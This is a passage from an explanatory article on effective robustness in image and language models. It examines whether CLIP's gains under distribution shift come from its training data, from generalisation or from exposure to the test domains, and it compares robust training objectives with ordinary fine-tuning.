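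Raw accuracies also varied widely between test sets. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model averaged 86.0% accuracy on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

Noise may partly explain the missing pattern. When a model's accuracy is close to chance on a test set, as OPT's was on PAWS, its differences from the curve are mostly random and can't correlate reliably with other results. The study also covers a single task and uses only ordinary fine-tuning, so a robust objective might produce gains that carry over better to other shifts. But in Taori and colleagues' image tests, the gains from data augmentation didn't carry over consistently between natural shifts. A model trained with a robust objective may score above the line on one benchmark because it has adapted to that shift alone, and only tests on several different shifts can show whether its gains extend further.

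## How far does pretraining move models off the line, and through what?

In the tests by Taori and colleagues, only training on more data raised effective robustness on several kinds of natural shift, and the gains were small. They tested 30 models that had learned from far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. Some of the results on ImageNetV2 were:

| Model | Extra training data | ρ |
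|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt networks | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images collected by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

The gain didn't grow with the amount of data. The 11,000-class collection is by far the smallest of the three but gave the largest gain, and the ResNet-101 gained nothing from 300 times as many images as ordinary models use. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so −0.23 is effectively zero. EfficientNet-L2 had a higher ρ on the runs of video frames, 2.4 points on one collection and 7.4 on the other.

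### CLIP's much larger gain

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, moved much further from the line. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training pushed each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph zero-shot, a user embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the class whose phrase has the embedding closest to the image's.

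The best of OpenAI's first CLIP models had exactly the same ImageNet accuracy as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, which makes the two easy to compare. The last column below is a later and larger open model, OpenCLIP G/14, with the accuracies given in LAION's *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP*. (LAION is a group that publishes open image-text datasets.)

| Test set | ResNet-101 | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP G/14 |
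|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 25.2% | 60.2% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 69.3% |

If the ResNet-101 lies on the line, the difference between the first two columns is roughly CLIP's effective robustness. That is about 6 points on ImageNetV2 and between 35 and 51 points on renditions, ObjectNet and sketches. The estimate is rough because some of these sets cover only a subset of the ImageNet classes, and the two models may not be equally accurate on that subset. The 74 points on ImageNet-A are harder to interpret, because its images were chosen for being misclassified by a ResNet-50, which is similar to the ResNet-101.

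CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2 is also less useful than its ρ suggests. CLIP loses 6.1 points of accuracy there, about half the usual 11.9. But the top ImageNet network in Recht and colleagues' 2019 study reached 72.2% on the same images, 2 points more than CLIP, because it was much more accurate on ImageNet to begin with. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly found that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on the natural shifts, and higher relative robustness on all of them except ImageNetV2. On the benchmark's other tests, which do not use natural shifts, CLIP generally did no better than the standard models.

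Another possible explanation is that CLIP can use whatever class names a test set has, whereas an ImageNet classifier can only predict one of its 1,000 classes. For example, one of the video collections has a class "person", and the nearest ImageNet classes are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Giving CLIP the test set's own class names raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on that collection and by 8.3 on the other. But it added only 2.3 points on ObjectNet and nothing on the other four shifted sets in the table, so this flexibility explains little of the differences on those five sets.

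The two CLIP models also have different strengths. OpenCLIP is 3.9 points more accurate on ImageNet and 8.7 on sketches, but level with OpenAI's model on ObjectNet and nearly 8 points worse on ImageNet-A. The models differ in training data, size and image resolution, so we can't tell from the table which of these explains the results.

### ImageNet as pretraining for other tasks

ImageNet can also be the broad pretraining set for models meant for other tasks. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and compared them with networks trained on those tasks from scratch. Pretraining raised both ID and OOD performance on all three. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned networks stayed on the same line as the networks trained from scratch, so pretraining improved them in the same way that a better architecture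 would. On the wildlife photographs, the fine-tuned networks followed a different line.

Miller and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether ImageNet contains useful variation that the task's own data lacks. ImageNet photographs show objects from many angles, which should help models recognize animals seen by an unfamiliar camera. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, so variation in viewpoint is of little use. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The wildlife line for models trained from scratch also fits its points poorly, so the distance between the two wildlife lines is uncertain.

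They also used ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 with no further training. ImageNet includes versions of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so one can enlarge the CIFAR-10 images and consider only the relevant outputs. These zero-shot networks did leave the line. Their accuracy on the remade test set was closer to their accuracy on the original one than the line predicts, though still lower.

They argue that training on CIFAR-10 gives a model an advantage on the original test set because the model learns patterns peculiar to CIFAR-10. A zero-shot network has learned from neither source, so it lacks this advantage. The remaining drop suggests that the new images are also harder for current models.

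Two zero-shot CLIP models were only slightly above the line on the same pair of test sets. The ImageNet networks were further above it, although ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million. So at least on CIFAR-10, some of the effective robustness of zero-shot models comes from not training on the ID data, whatever they trained on instead.

This makes "in-distribution" harder to define for CLIP. The comparison above uses ImageNet accuracy as the ID accuracy, but CLIP never trained on ImageNet's training set. Suppose two models are both 60% accurate on sketches, but one is 85% accurate on ImageNet because it has learned ImageNet's peculiarities, while the other is 76% accurate. The second model has a higher ρ even though it is no better at sketches.

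This can't explain CLIP's results on renditions. The highest accuracy on ImageNet-R among Taori and colleagues' models trained without extra data was 57.8%, while CLIP's is 88.9%. On ImageNetV2, where the best ImageNet networks are at least as accurate as CLIP, it could explain most of CLIP's result.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to find out which difference explained its robustness. Earlier experiments had shown that CLIP's architecture and size didn't affect its robustness, which left five candidates: the number of training images, their source, learning from captions, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart.

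**The number of images.** They ruled out the number of images using earlier results rather than a new experiment. Miller and colleagues had found that training on random subsets of the data moves a model along the line. Taori and colleagues had cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2 to 32 and, in a separate test, the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125. Neither change affected ρ on ImageNetV2.

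Taori and colleagues pointed out a gap in this evidence from their own experiment. More data might start to help only once ID accuracy is close to its ceiling, and subsets of ImageNet can't show that. There is some evidence from the other end of the scale. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites an observation by OpenCLIP's developers that CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models, which used 400 million. If so, a CLIP model needs an enormous dataset to be accurate, but not to be off the ImageNet line.

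**Learning from captions.** Testing this requires training on the same images with and without text. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where their owners had given them titles, descriptions and tags. Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images back to their original text and called the result ImageNet-Captions. For 94% of these images, the text contained the name of the image's class.

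They then trained a CLIP model on these images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same images with class labels. On most of the shifts, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. So learning from captions doesn't produce effective robustness by itself.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn much language from, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's fully trained text encoder. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Replacing the captions with a template containing the class name also raised ImageNet accuracy, from 31.5% to 50.5%, and again the models moved along the line. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions have no effective robustness. Like supervised ImageNet models, they typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy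 on the shifted sets.

These models are weak, though. The best one trained on the original captions correctly classified 2.7% of the sketches and 10.9% of the renditions. Accuracies this low leave little to compare on some of the test sets.

The next experiment did the reverse, removing the language from data that do make CLIP robust. The data were YFCC-15M, nearly 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues started from an image encoder trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no text and trains the encoder to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings.

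They fine-tuned this encoder as an ordinary classifier, with labels from a crude text search. They kept an image only if its title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, and used that class as the label. This left 1.7 million images, 11% of the collection.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
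| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had about the same effective robustness as the first, although it learned only class labels from text. Both had much higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the images are responsible for the higher robustness.

Fang and colleagues tested over a hundred prompt variations on one trained CLIP model. They used the usual phrases, random words or no phrases, changed the source of the class names, and combined up to 80 phrases per class. Some variations raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, so the higher ρ isn't evidence that these prompts made the model more robust.

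Several networks pretrained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, using SimCLRv2 and other popular self-supervised methods, had little or no effective robustness.

Researchers concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use a huge variety of images that nobody has sorted into classes.

This argument by elimination is good but incomplete. The experiments show that neither captions nor a contrastive loss is sufficient to move models off the line when the training images come from ImageNet. They don't fully show that a contrastive loss is unnecessary with broader images, because the YFCC classifier was first trained with SimCLR, which also uses a contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues also trained a classifier from scratch on the labelled YFCC images, but its accuracy was too low for a useful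 comparison.

### Different data help with different shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether more diverse training data makes models more robust. They trained CLIP models on six sources of image-text pairs, with 5 to 15 million pairs from each: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web (LAION and Conceptual Captions).

No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and models trained on Reddit images had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. On renditions, Shutterstock and the two web collections were well ahead of the rest. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. Wikipedia is more carefully selected, but it didn't consistently beat sources with little filtering.

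Models trained on a mixture of 7.5 million Flickr images and 7.5 million LAION images followed a line between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. As the proportions changed, the line moved smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images gave the same line as the half-and-half mixture of 15 million. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, produced a combined model that also fell on this intermediate line. So a developer could estimate the effective robustness of a mixture without training a model on it.

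A simple model explains the pattern. As in Miller and colleagues' theory, there are two classes and a linear classifier in many dimensions. Each dataset has a direction that separates its classes, and a classifier trained on a dataset points in that dataset's direction θ, plus some random error. On the probit scale, such classifiers lie on a line through the point where both accuracies are 50%, with

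slope = [cos(θ_OOD, θ) · s_OOD] / [cos(θ_ID, θ) · s_ID]

Here θ_ID and θ_OOD are the directions of the two test sets, and s_ID and s_OOD measure the strength of the signal in each relative to the noise. The amount of training data and the size of the random error cancel out. They determine where a classifier falls on the line, but only the training distribution changes the slope.

When a developer mixes two sources, θ becomes a weighted average of their directions. Suppose the two test sets are equally noisy, so that the slope is the OOD component divided by the ID component. Source A has an ID component of 0.8 and an OOD component of 0.4, which gives a slope of 0.5. Source B has components of 0.5 and 0.45, and a slope of 0.9. An equal mixture has components of 0.65 and 0.425, and a slope of about 0.65. At an ID accuracy of 80%, OOD accuracy is 66% for A, 78% for B and 71% for the mixture.

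Mixing can still be worthwhile because it allows a larger training set, which may move the model further along its line. In the example, the mixture would match B's 78% once its ID accuracy reached 88%. Nguyen and colleagues warn specifically that the weaker source dilutes effective robustness.

Their model also implies a limit on DRO, though they don't point it out. Słowik and Bottou showed that group DRO usually amounts to ordinary training on a reweighted mixture of the groups. If each group is one source of pretraining data, the mixture's line must lie between those of the best and worst sources. DRO could then find good proportions, as it does in DoReMi, but for any one shift it couldn't beat the best single source's line.

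The theorem assumes that training algorithms differ only in how much random error they add. A robust objective might still break that assumption by systematically changing the classifier's direction.

Filtering is more promising than mixing, at least in theory. Nguyen and colleagues consider a filter that is more likely to keep an example the more it agrees with an existing, more robust model. They prove that a new model trained on the filtered data has a better slope than one trained on everything, though the slope can't exceed the filtering model's. LAION similarly used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard web images that didn't match their captions.

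A diverse dataset may teach a model to recognise things in unfamiliar styles, or it may simply include the styles the model is tested on. The second explanation is plausible because *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that CLIP models trained on only one domain, such as natural photographs, generalise to others about as poorly as ImageNet models.

### The same pattern in language models

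Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied the same question in language models. They fitted their shifted power law, which relates a model's loss on general text to its loss on test questions, separately for each training set-up, using 200 to 800 checkpoints per set-up. They first estimated the lowest achievable loss on each kind of text, then the two constants that determine the curve's shape. Finally, they changed one part of the set-up at a time and checked whether the curve moved.

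The effect of the data is easiest to see in pairs of Mamba and Llama models with about 420 million parameters each, trained on about 8 billion tokens (pieces of text). Lower losses are better.

| Pretraining data | Mamba, general text | Mamba, test questions | Llama, general text | Llama, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 | 4.75 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
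| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.70 | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predict general text almost equally well, but their losses on the test questions differ by 0.87. Switching from Mamba to Llama changes the loss on these questions by at most 0.16. The models trained on The Pile predict general text best but do much worse on the questions than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

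As with images, which data are better depends on the test. Two thirds of that 0.87 comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which educational pages are likely to help with. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, the Mamba model trained on C4 has the lower loss.

Smaller changes to the data, such as removing duplicates from The Pile, also moved the curve slightly. The training procedure hardly mattered. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried a tenfold difference in learning rate, two schedules for lowering it, two strengths of weight decay, and context lengths from about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. Changing the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, moved the curve only slightly.

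The study trained all of its models with a standard loss and none with a robust objective, so it can't show that the choice between ERM and DRO makes no difference to language models. It acknowledges this and cites a 2024 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which one change to the training procedure, gradually deepening the network, did change how loss on text translated into accuracy on tasks.

The image experiments have the same limitation. Fang and colleagues compared contrastive losses with classification losses, and Nguyen and colleagues used CLIP's loss throughout. To settle whether a robust objective adds anything during pretraining, researchers would need to compare a CLIP model pretrained with DRO to an ordinary one pretrained on the same images.

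### Pretraining against the training objective

Group DRO works best on datasets with a known spurious feature, which also allow a more direct comparison. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether group DRO improves a network's features or only its use of them. They trained networks with each method, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on held-out data with equal numbers from every group, so any remaining difference had to come from the features.

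| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | ERM, last layer retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| CelebA | 44% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Satellite images | 31% | 42% | 33% | 43% |
| MultiNLI | 67% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| CivilComments | 61% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

Before retraining, group DRO is far ahead on most of the datasets. Afterwards the two methods are within 2 points of each other on all five. ERM had evidently learned to recognise both the birds and the backgrounds, but its last layer relied too much on the backgrounds. Group DRO's advantage came mostly from correcting that weighting. The comparison favoured group DRO, because Izmailov and colleagues searched for its best settings but did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy.

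Retraining the last layer requires group labels for the held-out data, so ERM with a retrained layer also uses the group information that gives group DRO its advantage. On the satellite images it has another advantage, since the held-out images are from 2016 or later, like the test images, and the original training images are older.

Changing the pretrained network affected the features more than replacing ERM with group DRO did. All the image networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet. When Izmailov and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt, a more modern pretrained network, and kept ERM and the retrained last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 91% to 97% on Waterbirds, from 89% to 92% on CelebA and from 42% to 50% on the satellite images. Replacing ERM with group DRO under the same conditions had changed these figures by −1, +2 and +1 points. ConvNeXt differs from the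 ResNet-50 in architecture as well as pretraining, so not all of the gain is due to pretraining, but in separate experiments they also found that the pretraining strategy strongly affected the features.

This may not be *effective* robustness. Across the ERM networks, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose linearly with ID accuracy, so the better networks may have moved along a line rather than above it.

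*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest equivalent for domains absent from the task's training data. It compares methods of fine-tuning the same CLIP model on five DomainBed datasets, leaving out one domain at a time for testing. None of the methods is a form of DRO, and the closest is CORAL, which uses domain labels to make the features of different training domains statistically similar.

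They also split the test images by how well CLIP had understood them *before* fine-tuning. Their measure is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the embedding of its correct label. Images with a similarity between 0.21 and 0.4 counted as well aligned, and those between 0.15 and 0.21 as poorly aligned. (They discarded the rest, because too many images below 0.15 had wrong labels, and those above 0.4 often had the answer written in the picture.)

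| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL's objective made almost no difference over ERM, and both left the model less accurate than it was before fine-tuning. The methods that helped, MIRO and CLIPood, keep the model close to its pretrained state. The choice of method made a difference of more than 12 points, mainly because the methods differed in how much of the pretraining they preserved.

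Every method was far less accurate on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit what the model learned in pretraining and fail to learn new features that carry over to other domains. The drop is partly due to these images being harder, often because the object is small or shares the picture with other things. Even a model trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them. CLIPood lost nearly 28, so weak pretraining could account for somewhat less than half of its loss. The comparison doesn't include ID accuracies, so we can't tell from it which methods are above the line.

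Of the five datasets, pretraining helped least on the one made up of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 33.2%, ERM raised it to 39.0%, and CLIPood reached 58.5%. A model that had also trained on photographs from the test location reached 92.4%.

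## Is the gain from pretraining generalisation or exposure?

If CLIP was trained on millions of drawings from the web, scoring above the ImageNet line on sketches and paintings doesn't show that it can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style.

Exposure can take two forms. The training data may contain the test images themselves or near-copies of them, or it may contain other images of the same kind, such as a sketch of a cat when the test set has a sketch of a dog. The second form is domain contamination, and searching for duplicates can't detect it.

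### Removing the closest images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for near-duplicates of test images. It found near-duplicates for 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch, 1% of ImageNet-R and none of ObjectNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of sketches correctly when the collection held a near-identical image, but 35% when the closest image was quite different. This gap alone is weak evidence that exposure raises accuracy, since the most typical drawings are probably both easy to recognise and common on the web.

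So they started from LAION-200M, a version of the collection without duplicates, and added ImageNet's own training images. For each test image, they deleted every web image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was, measuring similarity with the embeddings of an existing CLIP model. This left the test images no closer to the web data than to ImageNet. They then retrained on the remaining data.

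For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 68%. The ImageNet line predicts roughly 14% on sketches at that ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness was still about 31 points, compared with about 36 before the deletion. The equivalent deletions lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet-R and by less than half a point on the other test sets.

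Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. But they had deleted particular sketches and left the domain in place. After the deletion, 8.9 million of the remaining images had at least 90% of the similarity needed for deletion, against 131,000 images in ImageNet. They acknowledged this gap, and explained that removing every sketch would require a reliable way to recognise one. (Does a tattoo count? A small drawing on a photographed mug?)

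### Removing the whole domain

Several of the same researchers then built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by texture. Images that keep fine texture, such as fur or wood grain, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as cartoons or line drawings, counted as renditions. Mixed cases, including collages and images that were mainly text, counted as ambiguous.

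They used 13,000 of these images to train classifiers built on CLIP, and chose one to detect natural images and another to detect renditions. They set a strict threshold for both, so that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct, but this made each classifier miss more than half of the images it was meant to detect. The classifiers produced a set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions, and the remaining 64% of LAION-200M was set aside as ambiguous.

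At this threshold, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M and at least 0.4% of ImageNet. At the ordinary threshold, the estimates are 13.9% and 1.2%. At least 6.4% of the web images left over from the 2023 study, or about 12 million, were still renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images that differed in how many renditions they contained. They also cleaned the test sets, because some of the "renditions" in them were photographs. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned sets:

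| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, although it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding natural images did not close the gap. When rendition accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the models trained only on natural images had much lower effective robustness and lay much closer to the ImageNet-trained networks.

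This is strong evidence that exposure accounts for most of CLIP's advantage on renditions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers did not match the objects shown in the two sets, and the natural-only set lacks the ambiguous images, many of which have some drawn elements. But neither problem lowered accuracy on natural images, and replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy.

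The result doesn't hold on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs. On these test sets, models trained only on LAION's natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Exposure to drawings therefore can't explain CLIP's gain on ObjectNet. Web photographs may still cover odd viewpoints and cluttered rooms better than ImageNet does, which would be another kind of exposure. Nobody has tested this by removing such photographs from the training data, and it is hard to see how a classifier would identify them.

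The researchers also varied the proportions of the two domains. A model trained on more photographs needed somewhat fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, but adding renditions was far more efficient than adding photographs. For a fixed number of images, the best mix was 25% to 50% renditions according to the paper's text but 50% to 75% according to a figure caption, so we can conclude only that a roughly equal mix works well.

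### Learning a style from other styles

CLIP might still learn something from varied data that carries over to a style it never trained on. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by leaving out one style at a time. Their training sets combined ordinary captioned photographs with clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw images (crude doodles). They kept the total training set size and the test images about the same.

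| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside the test's list of classes | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

The other styles alone provided about 40% of the gain from full exposure. Some of this is real generalisation, but clip art and paintings have a good deal in common with sketches, so sketches weren't entirely new to the model. Adding sketches of objects that weren't in the test raised the share to 70%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this explains the result of the 2023 study, in which CLIP was trained without the sketches closest to the test but with millions of others. CLIP could have combined what it learned about drawings in general with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

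This kind of combination can fail badly. When the added sketches covered some classes on the test's list but not the ones being tested, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. The model had probably learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes that had sketches in training. For the quickdraw doodles, accuracy was 50.7% on classes with doodles in training and 1.7% on the rest. In the network, doodles shared fewer features and pathways with other styles, which would explain why knowledge from those styles didn't transfer.

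These models trained on roughly half a million to 10 million images, far fewer than OpenAI's models did. A test of larger models needs images that the web doesn't contain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual artificial corruptions (blur, noise and compression) are common in web images. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from bent vertical strips or from tiles that are themselves photographs.

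A large network pretrained on two billion web images and fine-tuned on ImageNet classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly, choosing among 16 classes. Its accuracy averaged 57% over the six distortions, and 88% after further training on images with those distortions. Exposure added about 30 points, but 57% is already far above the 6% expected from guessing. The best of the 58 models in the study matched the best human participants on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. These results show that modern models can handle some unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues did not fit a line predicting accuracy from in-distribution performance, so the results don't show how much of this ability comes from pretraining.

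Having similar images in the training data isn't sufficient either. Teterwak and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted whether the model would classify it correctly. How closely CLIP had matched the image to its label before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. (That is less surprising than it sounds, because a good match to the label is nearly the same thing as a correct zero-shot answer.)

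### A second in-distribution test set

Exposure also makes it harder to choose an ID test set. Shi and colleagues show that whether CLIP appears effectively robust can depend on using ImageNet accuracy as its ID accuracy.

Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet-trained models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the ImageNet models. Shi and colleagues then made an ID test set for YFCC from held-out images whose tags matched exactly one ImageNet class. At the same accuracy on that set, the ImageNet models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2. Each family looked robust when the ID test set came from the other family's data.

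The plane they fit instead of a line uses both ID accuracies, x and y:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here expit is the inverse of the logit, and w_x, w_y and b are constants fitted by least squares. The fit includes models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two.

To see how a model can be above a line but on the plane, take invented constants w_x = 0.4, w_y = 1 and b = −1.2, and suppose these three models lie exactly on the plane:

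| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Web accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on ImageNet | 75% | 50% | 31.9% |
| B, trained on web images | 75% | 70% | 52.2% |
| C, trained on ImageNet | 90% | 70% | 62.9% |

A line through the ImageNet models A and C predicts 31.9% out-of-distribution accuracy for B, which has 75% ImageNet accuracy, so B appears to have an effective robustness of 20 points. If the prediction uses only web accuracy, C has the same ID accuracy as B but 11 points higher out-of-distribution accuracy, so the ImageNet model appears robust instead. If the prediction uses both accuracies, all three models have an effective robustness of zero.

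Real models fit this pattern surprisingly well. For models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images or on mixtures, ImageNet accuracy alone explained little of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, with an R² of 0.22. Adding accuracy on a LAION test set raised the R² to 0.98. Most of the effective robustness disappeared:

| Models and shifted test set | ρ with one ID test set | ρ with two |
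|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC-15M, average of four sets | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| CLIP trained on 15 million LAION images, average of four sets | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP, ImageNetV2 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| OpenCLIP, ObjectNet | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet-Sketch | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet-R | +39.8 | +7.5 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Those models were used to fit the plane, and web-trained models have unusually high web accuracy for their ImageNet accuracy, so the fitted plane can tilt to absorb almost any consistent difference between the groups. The OpenCLIP models, trained on LAION-400M, are a better check because Shi and colleagues left them out of the fit. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but a noticeable gain remained on ImageNet-R.

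Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. That follows from their definition, but a ρ of zero on the plane doesn't separate exposure from generalisation. The LAION test set presumably contains renditions in about the same proportion as LAION itself, so training on drawings raises a model's ID accuracy, and the plane removes that advantage. A model that had learned more general features from varied photographs would also do better on the LAION test set, and the plane would remove that advantage too. The removal experiments are more informative because they change the training data and keep the test fixed.

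The method also requires a test set for each training distribution. Shi and colleagues note that this rules out models whose training data is private, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

### Contamination in newer models

Language models have the same problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, an open language model, and all of its later training data for semantic duplicates. These are training items that differ in wording from a test problem but teach how to solve it. At least 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces had such a duplicate, as did every problem in MBPP, another programming benchmark. Standard filters caught few of them, and the best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates.

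They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, but not on a related set of detective puzzles. Training on texts that merely resembled the problems barely helped. At the rate of duplication that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, the gain on the unduplicated half was still 10 to 11 points. So, as with the sketches, deleting copies of the test items would not remove the advantage. However, the detective puzzles are a poor control, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them and a real improvement might not have shown up in its scores.

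*OODBench* estimates, with 95% confidence, that the overlap between its OOD images and the training data is at most 5% for at least 90% of open models that take both images and text. This suggests that the models saw few of these particular images in training, but it is weaker evidence that they hadn't seen the same domains. Only 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, yet millions of other drawings still accounted for the gain.

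Tabular models allow a cleaner comparison because some are pretrained entirely on synthetic tables, so they can't have trained on anything from the test domain. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests nine pretrained models on three TableShift datasets. Those pretrained on real tables had the highest OOD accuracy, but their accuracy dropped about as much as that of the models pretrained on synthetic tables. The relation between ID and OOD accuracy also held for the pretrained models. The paper attributes the advantage of real data to a better fit on ID data, which would be movement along the line. It uses only three datasets, and the size of a drop is a cruder measure than ρ, but the result fits the view that pretraining raises models above the line mainly when it covers the shifted domain.

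### Coverage as a kind of robustness

Whether the gain comes from generalisation or exposure arguably does not matter to a user. If someone needs a model to recognise sketches, training it on sketches is a good way to get one. DRO itself is only meant to give good performance over a chosen set of distributions. Training on data from many domains is another way to prepare for such a set, and it has worked better in practice.

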